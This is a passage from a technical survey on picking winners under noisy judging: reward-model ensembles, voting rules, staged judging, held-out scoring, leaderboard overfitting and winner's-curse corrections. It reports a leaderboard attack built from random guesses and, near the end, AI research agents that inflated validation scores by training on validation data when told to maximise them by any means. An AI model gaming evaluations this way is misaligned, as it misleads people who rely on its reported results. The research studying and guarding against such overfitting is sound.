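Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a starting model with ensembles whose members each had a different one. In a summarisation task, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time. An ensemble from one starting model raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble from five raised it to 90%.

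But all the reward models shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on an ensemble's scores, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Reward models trained to check facts gave higher scores to short summaries with few numbers, which contain less that could be wrong.

More recent work supports the more cautious view. Afrin and Shihab used a small model to write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Selecting answers by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer on 12 problems, compared with 9 for the best single reward model. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 44 problems, so averaging missed most of the possible gain. Averaging reduced the inflation of the winning score much more clearly than it improved the choice of answer.

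### Averages, medians, minimums and votes

Averaging the judges' scores is the most precise way to combine them when the judges are equally good and their errors are normally distributed. The median protects against one judge who is badly fooled, but it ignores much of the other judges' information. With independent normal errors, the median of five judges is about as precise as the average of 3.5 judges.

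Taking the minimum score gives every judge nearly a veto. A bad entry can win only if it fools all of them, which is useful when judges occasionally give scores that are far too high. But one harsh judge can eliminate an excellent entry. The judges must also use the same scale, or the strictest one will determine the result. Eisenstein and colleagues had to correct for this in training, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores for a prompt, so all of those scores can be shifted by any constant.

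Results for the minimum are mixed. It did well in Coste and colleagues' tests, but Eisenstein and colleagues found it worse overall than the alternatives, with the average usually at or near the top. Afrin and Shihab found no rule clearly better than the average. On their 120 problems, the minimum chose correctly on 13 and the average on 12. One possible reason for the difference is that Coste and colleagues used far more candidates and deliberately included wrong labels, which make it more likely that one model gives some candidate an absurdly high score.

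When judges return pass or fail, the selection rule must set how many of them have to pass an answer for it to be accepted. Suppose that 2% of answers are correct and that each judge passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are correct. In the last column, half of each judge's false positives come from wrong answers that every judge passes, and all other errors are independent.

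| Rule | All errors independent | 5% of wrong answers fool every judge |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 16% | 16% |
| Two of three judges | 41% | 26% |
| All three judges | 94% | 23% |

Requiring judges to be unanimous is extremely effective against independent errors, but slightly worse than a majority vote against errors the judges share. It rejects more correct answers and still accepts the wrong answers that fool every judge.

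More complicated voting rules have helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each one's typical confusions, but these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues trained a system to choose among four voting rules from 100 labelled examples, and it chose a plain majority on all eight outside datasets. Their study also found that removing one small group of similar judges corrected the verdict on 104 of the 319 RewardBench pairs that the ten-judge panel had got wrong. That count ignores the pairs the panel had got right, so removing the group might not help overall.

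### Whether a larger jury discourages contestants

Human contestants may respond to the number of judges. *Contests with a Jury* (Rivas, 2024) models two contestants who choose how hard to work. Each juror votes for one of them, and the majority decides. The chance of winning a juror's vote depends on the contestants' relative effort. A little extra effort that wins over one juror changes the result only if the others are evenly split.

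Adding jurors gives contestants more people to persuade but makes each juror less likely to be decisive. Effort is proportional to the number of jurors times the chance that a given juror is decisive. The next table assumes that the stronger contestant has a 70% chance of winning each juror's vote.

| Jurors | Chance that one juror is decisive | Effort, compared with one juror |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
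| 3 | 42% | 1.26 |
| 5 | 26% | 1.32 |
| 7 | 19% | 1.30 |
| 9 | 14% | 1.23 |

Effort peaks at five jurors. If the stronger contestant won 80% of votes, it would peak at one juror, and if they won 60%, at more than 20. Between equal contestants, a larger jury never reduces effort. These figures hold only if effort has a fairly small influence on each juror, since otherwise the model has no stable solution of this kind.

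The effect is small for panels of ordinary size, and it doesn't apply to best-of-N sampling, which has no incentive effect. It could matter to a laboratory deciding how much to invest in a leaderboard entry. Training on a panel's majority verdict can create a similar problem even without a motive, because persuading one more judge adds no reward unless it changes the majority, whereas an average score would reward the improvement.

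### More entries or more judgments of each

Suppose an organiser can afford 64 judgments. If N entries each get J judgments, the winner's expected quality above the mean is

k(N) × s² / √(s² + e² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/J))

With s = 1, e = 2 and independent errors, judging each of 16 entries four times gives each average score an error variance of 4/4, or 1. The average scores then have a standard deviation of √2. Since k(16) is 1.77, the winner's expected quality is 1.77/√2, or 1.25. The table compares other ways to divide the same budget.

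| Entries × judgments of each | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | **1.05** |
| 32 × 2 | 1.19 | **1.12** | 1.03 |
| 16 × 4 | **1.25** | 1.10 | 0.94 |
| 8 × 8 | 1.16 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 4 × 16 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The more correlated the judges' errors are, the better it is to judge more entries fewer times each. Once ρ exceeds about 0.45, judging 64 entries once each beats every other division in the table. Several of the AI panels described above have correlations at or near that level, although these are for right-or-wrong verdicts and may not carry over exactly to scores. Judging more entries also works better when the judge is more accurate. With e = 1 and independent errors, judging 32 entries twice each is best.

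The table assumes that producing entries uses none of the budget. If each entry instead uses as much as ten judgments, an organiser with a budget equivalent to 160 judgments should get about eight entries and judge each ten times, assuming independent errors. Extra entries also add risk when the judge's errors don't fit the normal model.

When the entries are whole models, each judgment covers one model's answer to one test question, so the organiser must also choose the number of questions. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, divides the error variance in a model's average score, simplified here, into

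A/(questions) + B/(judges) + C/(questions × judges)

A measures how much models' relative strength varies between questions, B measures how differently the judges rate the same model, and C covers everything else. Adding questions does not reduce B. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of everyday requests to chatbots, two judges and 30 questions (60 scores per model) were more reliable than one judge and 150 questions. That comparison drew on nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, so adding a second judge would help less if all the judges were good.

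Changing the scoring method can help more than adding judges. Anand found that one judge was enough for a reliability of 0.8 if it compared answers in pairs, though an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second. The study counts only disagreement between judges as error, so it shows that one judge can replace the panel but doesn't test whether the panel is right.

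If a model produces many answers, the organiser can also rotate the judges. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), one judge scores each answer and every judge takes an equal number of turns. Differences in the judges' severity then cancel, as they would if every judge scored every answer, but the same budget covers more answers. Choosing a judge at random for each answer uses the same budget but leaves some of those differences in the result. Rotation works less well when the organiser must learn how reliable each judge is. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) found that spreading a small number of comparisons over more judges can make a ranking worse, because each judge then makes too few comparisons.

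### Judging in stages

Like the conference screening described earlier, staged judging removes weak entries quickly and leaves more judgments for those that might win.

In 1996 the Mathematical Contest in Modeling, a competition for students, gave contestants its own judging as a problem. Eight judges had to choose three winners from 100 papers, and all three had to be among the best six. Contestants had to find the scheme in which each judge read the fewest papers. They also had to allow for some judges being stricter than others, since one might give an average of 70 points and another 80.

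One possible schedule is:

| Round | Papers | New readings per paper | Readings per judge | Papers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 25 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

Each judge reads 43 papers instead of 100, and all eight read every finalist. If the judges' errors are independent and as large as the spread of quality, a paper as good as the typical third best has about a 1% chance of elimination in the first round and 5% in the second. These figures assume that the organiser has corrected for differences in the judges' severity. In the first round, subtracting each judge's average score is a reasonable correction if papers are assigned at random, because an average over 25 papers is fairly stable. In later rounds each judge's pile is small, so the organiser should estimate severity from all the scores given so far.

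Judging in stages also improves the 64-judgment example. Suppose the organiser uses 32 judgments to score 32 entries once each, uses the other 32 to score the best eight four more times each, and then picks the finalist with the highest average across all five scores. With independent errors, numerical integration gives an expected quality of about 1.47, compared with 1.25 for the best single-stage plan. With ρ = 0.5 the gain is smaller, from 1.05 to about 1.12.

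Sequential halving, a form of successive halving, turns this idea into a general rule. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) describes a version that divides the budget equally between rounds and drops half of the entries after each. With 16 entries and 64 judgments, the schedule is:

| Round | Entries | New judgments of each | Total for each so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
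| 4 | 2 | 8 | 15 |

The two finalists get 15 judgments each, compared with four if the organiser divides the budget equally. But the first round gives each entry only one noisy judgment, so with e = 2 and s = 1, it eliminates the best of the 16 entries roughly one time in five.

*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) uses a similar schedule to select among versions of the software that runs an AI agent. Every version is tested on 30 items, and the best 30 versions continue. After 60 items each, the best 15 continue, and after 120, the best eight. The winner is the best of those eight after 300 items. If the search produced 100 versions, this would take 6,240 tests instead of the 30,000 needed to test every version on all 300 items.

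Judging unfinished work can save even more, but only if the early version predicts the final one. In *Latent-Kernel Discrete Flow Maps for Few-Step Generation* (2026), which tests a method for generating text in a few steps, successive halving needed about a third as many calls as full scoring, but choosing among eight candidates after the first step was no better than choosing at random.

Statisticians developed ranking-and-selection methods for choosing among noisy alternatives. These methods are used to direct further judgments to where they would help most, mainly to entries that are close to the leader or hard to score. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten AI tests, describes one such method, UCB-E, which gives more tests to candidates whose scores could plausibly turn out to be the highest. The method in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) is instead designed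 to keep the largest scoring error small across all answers. That is useful for grading, but in a contest it wastes judgments on entries that have no chance of winning.

According to the survey, nearly tied candidates can use up almost the whole budget. With e = 2, an organiser needs about 22 independent judgments of each of two entries to have a 95% chance of picking the better one if their true qualities differ by 1, and about 87 if they differ by 0.5. An organiser who only wants a good result can stop earlier, because choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal entries sacrifices little quality. In a prize contest, however, that mistake may matter to the runner-up, who misses the prize despite having the better entry.

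Stages can also use different methods of judging. *BOSS* (2026) groups a model's samples by their final answer and keeps the most common answers. It then uses the rest of the budget for repeated pairwise comparisons, in random order, between the answers that could still win. This works for questions with short final answers, but it may eliminate a rare correct answer before any judge sees it.

An expensive judge is best used in the last round, especially if its errors differ from those of the earlier judges. Entries that survive the early rounds tend to be ones the first judges overrate, and more scores from the same judges will repeat the shared part of that error. For example, a cheap language model could reduce 1,000 candidates to 20 for an expert to read. The expert can correct the order of the 20 but cannot recover a good entry that the model rejected, so the first cut should keep plenty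 of entries.

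## Scoring finalists on held-out material

Judging in stages improves the choice of a winner, but the winner's score is still too high. The finalists got through partly on lucky scores, and the last round favours the luckiest of them. To find out how good the winner is, the organiser has to score it again on material that wasn't used to choose it.

Before looking at any scores, the organiser sets aside a random part of the test questions. The candidates compete on the rest until one wins. The organiser uses the reserved questions only once, to score the winner. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping such questions in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

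The held-out material must not inform any earlier decision, including which prompts to try, when to stop training and which odd results to rerun. Duplicate questions can end up in both the held-out material and the material used for those decisions without anyone noticing. Hu and Tang found 12 questions with identical wording on both sides of one of their splits, although removing them did not change the main conclusions.

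In best-of-N sampling, the winner is an answer to one question, so the organiser can't try it on others. The held-out material has to be a different check on the same answer, such as extra unit tests or a judge who took no part in the choice. A prize contest can use a second panel of judges.

### Why the second score is unbiased

Suppose for now that the judge's errors average out over questions. Let q(a) be the true quality of candidate a, and H(a) its average score on the held-out questions. For any candidate fixed in advance,

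average of H(a) = q(a)

Let w be the winner. The organiser chose w with other questions, so learning that candidate a won reveals nothing about which questions are in the held-out set. Therefore

average of H(w), given that w = a, is q(a)

This is true of every candidate that could have won, so H(w) − q(w) averages zero no matter how many candidates competed or how lucky the winner was. The proof assumes that the held-out questions are a random sample of the questions that matter.

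The proof fails once the choice depends on H. If candidate a wins because of its held-out score, the held-out questions probably suited it, so H(a) is too high on average. An organiser who scores two equally good finalists on H and reports the higher score overstates the winner by 0.56 standard errors on average. With five, the figure is 1.16. An organiser who compares finalists on fresh questions therefore needs a third set of questions to score the winner.

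A team can make the same mistake when it tests one candidate at a time. Suppose its candidates are all equally good, and it keeps testing new ones on the held-out material until one scores above their true quality. The score it reports is then 0.80 standard errors too high on average.

### How repeated use misleads

Reusing held-out data does more harm when someone uses earlier scores to build new entries. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst who does this with random data. Each example had 10,000 random variables and a random yes-or-no label, so no model could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. The analyst had 10,000 examples for training and 10,000 held out. They kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in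 both. They then combined 500 of these variables into a classifier, which was over 63% accurate on the held-out set.

A short calculation gives the same figure. By luck alone, about 32% of the variables are far enough from zero in the training set, and about 16% of those are also far enough in the same direction in the held-out set, which leaves about 500 of the 10,000. Their held-out correlations average about 1.5 standard errors, or 0.015. Each variable is almost useless alone, but together they move the classifier's total towards the right answer by √500 × 0.015, or 0.34, standard deviations, and Φ(0.34) is 63%.

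Contestants can do this deliberately using only a leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a contest with hidden yes-or-no labels. The contestant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote. With 4,000 labels and 400 sets of guesses, the best set scores about 52%, but the majority vote scores about 57%. On any other labels, the majority vote would score 50%.

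The error from this attack grows with √(k/n), much faster than the √(ln k / n) growth from picking the best of k unrelated guesses. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case error is smaller when each question has many possible answers instead of two.

### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle protects its final rankings by dividing the test set into public and private examples, which it mixes together and releases without labels. Teams submit predictions for the whole set and should not know which examples are public. The site shows public scores throughout the contest but reveals the private scores, which decide the winner, only at the end. In one contest that Blum and Hardt studied, 3,600 of the 12,000 test examples were public and 8,400 were private.

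The private set stops teams from winning through months of retries, whereas submission limits only slow them down. But the winner's private score is biased upward, because the winner is chosen for having the highest one. If 200 equally good teams are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the best private score on 8,400 examples will be about 1.2 points too high. As with Baidu's ImageNet submissions, shared mistakes probably make the real excess smaller. A sponsor who needs to know how well the winning model will work still has to test it on a third set.

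### The Ladder

A private set also does nothing to make the public scores more accurate. Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is to release fewer of them. The organiser chooses a step size, η, and the leaderboard treats each submission as follows:

1. It calculates the submission's score on the hidden labels.
2. If this beats the team's displayed best by more than η, it displays the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
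3. Otherwise it displays the old best again.

Teams can exploit only what they see. If the displayed score rises only in steps of at least 0.01, it can rise at most about 100 times, however often a team submits. This limits how many different score histories a team could see, and therefore how many different entries its method could produce in response. A hidden set large enough to score all of those possible entries accurately will also score the team's actual entries accurately.

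Up to constant factors, the Ladder's error is at most (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), while the attack can raise an ordinary leaderboard's error to √(k/n). No leaderboard can guarantee an error below about √(ln k / n).

The right step size is hard to guess, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the Ladder that sets its own. A new entry must beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. In their test with 4,000 labels, the attack produced a large error on an ordinary leaderboard but only a small one with this version. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, and the rankings hardly changed. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest contestants, but not that it helps, because there was little overfitting in that contest.

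Multiple accounts weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If someone held 30 accounts, as in the Baidu case, the organiser would need about 30 times as many examples.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, simplify the Ladder further by telling the contestant only whether an entry beat the current best. This makes the possible histories easy to count. If a given improvement can be reached through h histories, the score of the model that made it is within

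√(ln(2h/δ) / (2n))

of its true accuracy, except with probability δ. Suppose the organiser allows 50 entries and seven improvements, has 5,000 hidden examples, and wants 95% confidence in all seven scores together. The first entry always counts as an improvement, so h is 1 and its score is within 2.4 points of the truth. The seventh improvement could come after about 14 million different histories, and its score is within 4.7 points.

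Bertran and colleagues tested this with an AI agent that trains models. On all eight datasets, the agent did at least as well on held-out data when it received yes-or-no answers as when it received full scores. It apparently gained little from the exact scores, so a developer can withhold them without hurting performance much.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a different protection, called Thresholdout, for a team that wants to check many models against the same held-out set. For each model, the algorithm compares the training score with the held-out score. If they differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a budget. It stops returning scores when the budget runs out. The algorithm also adds noise to the threshold, so that the team can't work out the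 held-out score by testing models near the threshold.

A team whose models do not overfit learns almost nothing about the held-out set, so it can keep using the set. When the researchers repeated their experiment on meaningless data with a threshold of 0.04, the classifier no longer overfitted the held-out set. However, a returned score can be wrong by as much as the threshold.

The formal guarantee is too cautious for practical use. To check 100 models to within five points with 95% confidence, the published theorem requires about 5.5 million held-out examples, even with a budget of one. If the team fixed all 100 models in advance, about 1,700 examples would be enough. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their experiment were less strict than the proof requires, but those settings still prevented overfitting there.

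### What happened on Kaggle

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions, and found little overfitting. Public leaderboards would be nearly worthless if contestants behaved like Blum and Hardt's attacker.

They looked most closely at 34 contests scored by accuracy. In all but one, private scores rose in step with public ones. In the four contests with the most submissions, even the top 10% of entries had public and private scores within about one point of each other. Five of the 34 contests had larger average gaps. One had not split its data at random, three had very small test sets, and one had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. The researchers suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

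Large test sets explain much of this result. The busiest contest had 35,247 submissions, but its public set had 249,344 examples, so the standard error of a score was at most 0.1 points. Even if all the submissions had been equally good with independent errors, the highest score would have been only about 0.4 points too high.

Other evidence is similar. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites work in which image-recognition models ranked in almost the same order on new photographs as on the heavily reused ImageNet test. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds no overfitting to the validation data in about 60% of runs that tuned a model's settings, and some in the rest.

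### AI agents that choose by validation score

AI research agents now do this kind of tuning themselves. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran several on MLE-bench lite, a set of 22 past Kaggle contests in which an agent earns a medal if its solution scores high enough. Each agent spent up to 24 hours writing and revising programs, scored them on validation data and submitted the one with the highest score. In one agent's runs, the medal rate implied by the validation scores kept rising, while the real medal rate levelled off and then fell slightly.

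The researchers then picked each agent's final program by its test score instead of its validation score. The share of attempts that earned a medal rose by 9 to 13 percentage points, a large gain when the best agent's rate was 47.7%. For two of the agents, this change raised the share as much as using test scores throughout the search. Those agents had already written better programs but had not chosen them. When the researchers took the three programs with the highest validation scores and counted the best of them, the share rose by about 10 points.

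Better selection would probably gain less than this. If an agent picks the program with the highest test score and is then graded on that same score, lucky test results inflate its grade, which is the winner's curse again. Counting the best of three submissions inflates the grade in the same way. The researchers would need a third dataset to measure how much of the gain is real.

Bertran and colleagues found much less overfitting. Their agent trained models for up to several hundred rounds and chose among them by validation score, but its validation and held-out results stayed close on all eight datasets. With yes-or-no feedback, the gaps on the five classification datasets were between 0.0 and 1.9 points. One likely reason is that the validation sets were large, with 5,000 to 50,000 examples for these five. The studies also measure different things, and a one-point gap that is a small error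 in a score could still keep an agent from winning a medal in a close contest.

The agents did overfit when the researchers let them see the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. Of the 102 records the agents set, 38 had a validation result more than 10% better than the held-out one, often because the agent had trained on the validation examples. The researchers then asked a fresh agent, which had no access to the validation data, to rebuild each model from a description of at most 128 tokens. The rebuilt models fell clearly short of the originals for all 38 of these records and for 6 of the other 64. A team that has used up its held-out data could try the same test, but it would miss scores inflated by only a point or two.

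### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Hu and Tang's self-rewriting loops, described earlier, select on far fewer questions. In each of 20 rounds, the model receives four of its mistakes and writes four new versions of its instructions. The loop then compares these with the current version on the same n questions. The researchers scored the resulting instructions on 600 held-out questions.

In the main experiment, Hu and Tang tested two small Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), identifying what a bank customer wants (Banking77) and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). They wrote down their hypotheses beforehand and ran four combinations of model and task eight times each. The inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, but only 1 to 5 points with 256.

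A larger selection set sometimes led to better instructions too. On TREC, using 256 questions instead of 16 increased the held-out gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K it made no clear difference. On Banking77, loops with 16 questions raised scores on those questions by 12.5 points on average, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

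One reason is that good rewrites are rare. In earlier runs, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were better than the version they would replace. When most changes are harmful, a loop with a noisy score will accept many harmful ones.

Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and two widely used prompt optimizers. GEPA rewrites instructions after studying failures and returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a set of candidate instructions and searches among them. The table shows the results for the loop and GEPA when they started from instructions that already worked well. The reported gain is measured on the selection questions, and the real gain on the 600 held-out ones.

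| System and task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Real gain | Reported gain, 256 questions | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

When it started from a single sentence, GEPA with 16 validation questions overstated its gain by as much as 26.5 points. MIPROv2 overstated its gain by 6.6 points on Banking77, where it returned slightly worse instructions than it started with. These errors are in the scores the optimizers use to choose among candidates, so they don't cast doubt on GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

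A small selection set did not always lead to a worse choice. GEPA's real gains were no larger with 256 questions than with 16, perhaps because the smaller set let it try about ten times as many versions. MIPROv2 tried about the same versions with both sets, and its real gain on TREC was 11.4 points with 256 questions and 5.8 with 16. A developer can therefore sometimes search with a small set, as long as the final reported score comes from a different one.

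A small check removes most of the overstatement. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of each loop on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 questions uses to score its candidates. The reported gain was then right on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. But that error is still as large as many of the gains, so a single check of this size can't show whether a small improvement is real.

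Held-out questions did not help when the loops used them to make decisions. In select-then-confirm, the loop chose the best rewrite on half of its questions and kept it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. With 16 questions in total, these loops finished 1.6 points below loops that kept whichever version scored better. The standard error was 1.2 points, so the true difference could be zero, but there was no sign of a benefit.

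Select-then-confirm leaves only eight questions for the choice, and the loop reuses the same eight confirmation questions in every round, so they soon stop being fresh. Hu and Tang suggest another possible reason, which they call lock-in. The current version usually has a lucky score that a new version already has to beat, so a second test blocks more of the real improvements. A procedure that makes a single decision more reliable can therefore still lead to a worse result after 20 rounds. Reserved questions are more useful for measuring the final result.

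### Fresh questions with the same flawed judge

Held-out scoring removes luck, but not errors that follow a candidate to new questions. Let b(a) be the judge's average bias towards candidate a over all questions. The earlier proof then gives

average of H(w), given that w = a, is q(a) + b(a)

and the selection favours candidates with a high b.

In the earlier audit example, the score of the top-scoring candidate out of 100 was inflated by 17.6 points. If the judge's repeating error is a preference for that candidate's style, the judge will overrate it on fresh questions too, and held-out scoring will remove only about 5 of those points. Scoring by a different judge with unrelated errors would remove all 17.6.

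Fresh questions may not help at all when scoring a best-of-N system as a whole. The system samples N new answers to each question and the same judge picks one, so every score is again the highest of N. Measuring such a system requires a different judge or trusted labels.

A second judge trained on separate data may still share the first judge's errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines this problem in decisions such as which city a refugee should go to. Researchers often train one model on half of the past data to make these decisions, and another on the other half to estimate their outcomes. Splitting the data makes the models' random errors independent, but both models can still share a systematic error, because they have the wrong form (misspecification) or because their training pulls uncertain estimates towards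 a common value (regularisation).

Suppose refugees with a certain profession find work 30% of the time in city A and 40% of the time in city B. Few of them have gone to A, so both models use A's overall employment rate of 50% as their estimate for this group. The first model assigns these refugees to A, and the second predicts a gain of 10 points over city B, when the true effect is a loss of 10 points.

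Bastani and colleagues built a simulation that closely resembles a real refugee programme, except that no way of assigning people could beat random assignment. The usual method still produced an estimated gain of about 60%. Published estimates for refugee assignment range from 22% to 75%. The simulation does not prove that those gains are false, and one of the groups that published them has since confirmed gains with a method that does not depend on a predictive model.

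Splitting the data is enough if the second measurement is unbiased, as when a randomised trial compares a few treatments that would each apply to everyone. In AI selection, checking the winner against known correct answers comes closest to this. Two reward models trained on different halves of the same human preferences are more like the two refugee models. If the people who gave the preferences liked long answers, both reward models will give long answers higher scores.

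### How many questions to hold out

On m held-out questions, the score of a candidate with true accuracy p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). At 80% accuracy, this is 4 percentage points with 100 questions, 2 with 400 and 0.4 with 10,000. To measure an improvement, the developer should give the old and new versions the same questions. If only one version is right on a share d of the questions, the standard error of the improvement is about √(d/m). With d = 0.2, this is 2 points for 500 questions and 5.6 points for 64, which is close to the error that Hu and Tang measured.

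Questions in the held-out set can't be used to choose among candidates. Suppose a developer has 1,000 questions and 16 candidates whose true accuracies average about 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The table uses the normal model and treats the candidates' errors as independent, which overstates the noise somewhat because they all answer the same questions.

| Questions for choosing | Questions held out | Winner's lead over the average candidate | Inflation of the winner's selection score | Standard error of the held-out score |
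|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.2 | – |
| 800 | 200 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 500 | 500 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 800 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |

Holding out 200 questions lowers the winner's quality by only about 0.1 points, and holding out half lowers it by about 0.4. But in this example a held-out score can be less accurate than the raw score. The winner's raw score on all 1,000 questions has a typical error of about 1.6 points, including its upward bias, compared with 2.8 points for a score on 200 held-out questions. The raw score is usually too high, while the held-out score is equally likely to be too high or too low.

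Holding out questions helps most when the selection set is small or the number of candidates is large or unknown. With Hu and Tang's 16 selection questions, the inflation was so large that even 64 fresh questions gave a much better estimate. A developer can avoid the trade-off by writing new questions after choosing the winner, since only the winner and the version it would replace need to answer them.

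## Correcting and reporting the winner's score

A team that used every question to choose the winner, or a reader who has only the published leaderboard, has no new questions to test the winner on. Either can still estimate how much of the winning score is luck and subtract it. These corrections are less dependable than a test on new questions because each relies on assumptions about the candidates or the errors.

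### Shrinking the score towards the mean

In the normal model, a share R of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real. The simplest correction keeps only that share:

corrected score = mean + R × (score − mean)

Smith and Winkler proposed this kind of correction for the optimizer's curse. An audit of the judge can supply R. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) describes a version that estimates R from the candidates' own scores.

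Suppose 16 candidates answer 500 questions each and average 80%. The noise in each score has a variance of 80 × 20/500, or 3.2. If the 16 scores have a variance of 6.4, true quality accounts for the other half, so R is 0.5. A winner that scored 84.4% has a corrected score of 80 + 0.5 × 4.4, or 82.2%. If the candidates all answer the same questions, they share some of their errors, and the real R is higher.

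With few candidates, the estimate of R is imprecise. The variance of 16 scores has a standard error of about 37% of its value, so R in this example could easily be 0.21 or 0.63, which would put the corrected score at 80.9% or 82.8%.

Shrinkage makes the winner's score less accurate when the candidates' true quality is far from normally distributed. Suppose 15 candidates have a true accuracy of 80% and one has 90%. The best one wins almost every time, so its score is barely inflated. But the formula still cuts its score from 90% to about 87%, as if part of its lead were luck.

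The opposite mistake is likely on a public leaderboard, where a few similar models lead a long list of weaker ones. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated a leaderboard modelled on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software bugs. A form of shrinkage removed only 22% of the inflation in the winner's score. The weak models probably make the overall spread of quality look large, so the formula shrinks the scores too little, even though the leaders are too close for their order to mean much.

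### Conditional inference on the winner

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) shows how to correct the winner's score without assuming anything about how quality is distributed. The method requires only that the errors are roughly normally distributed and that their typical size is known.

Their conditional method gives an estimate and a confidence interval that are valid for the candidate that won. If the contest were run many times and we looked only at the runs that candidate A won, the estimate of A's quality would be too high in half of those runs and too low in the other half, and a 95% interval would contain A's true quality in 95% of those runs.

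An earlier version of the paper, from 2019, works through a case with two options. If the errors are independent, the winner's score is a normal draw that must have landed above the runner-up's score, since otherwise it would not have won. For any assumed true quality μ, the chance that a winner scores at least x when the runner-up scored y is

(1 − Φ((x − μ)/e)) / (1 − Φ((y − μ)/e))

where e is the standard error of a score. The estimate is the μ that makes this 50%, and the ends of the interval are the values that make it 2.5% and 97.5%. With more candidates, y is still the second-highest score. The next table gives the results in standard errors.

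| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Same as the score | 2.0 below the score to 2.0 above |
| 1 | 0.3 below the score | 3.9 below to 1.9 above |
| 0.5 | 1.1 below the score | 7.5 below to 1.8 above |
| 0.1 | 6.8 below the score | 37 below to 1.0 above |

A clear winner's score needs almost no correction. After a close finish, the interval can be too wide to be useful. A poor candidate that wins by luck usually wins narrowly, so a narrow win is compatible with very low quality. On a 500-question test with a standard error of 1.8 points, the interval for a winner that leads by one question reaches about 60 points below its score. According to the 2019 version, the average length of these intervals is infinite.

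*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) addresses the same problem with a rule for testing whether the winner beats a fixed standard. A candidate's p-value is the probability that it would score at least as well as it did if it only matched the standard. To pass at the 10% level, the winner's p-value must be less than a tenth of the runner-up's, so an excellent winner can fail the test because the runner-up is also excellent.

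Andrews and his co-authors therefore recommend a hybrid method unless someone needs the conditional guarantee. The hybrid method starts from a projection interval, which is wide enough to cover every candidate at once. For 16 candidates with independent errors, this interval extends about 2.95 standard errors on each side of the score instead of the usual 1.96. The method then applies the conditional calculation only within such a range, so the final interval can't become enormous. Its guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over whichever candidates might win.

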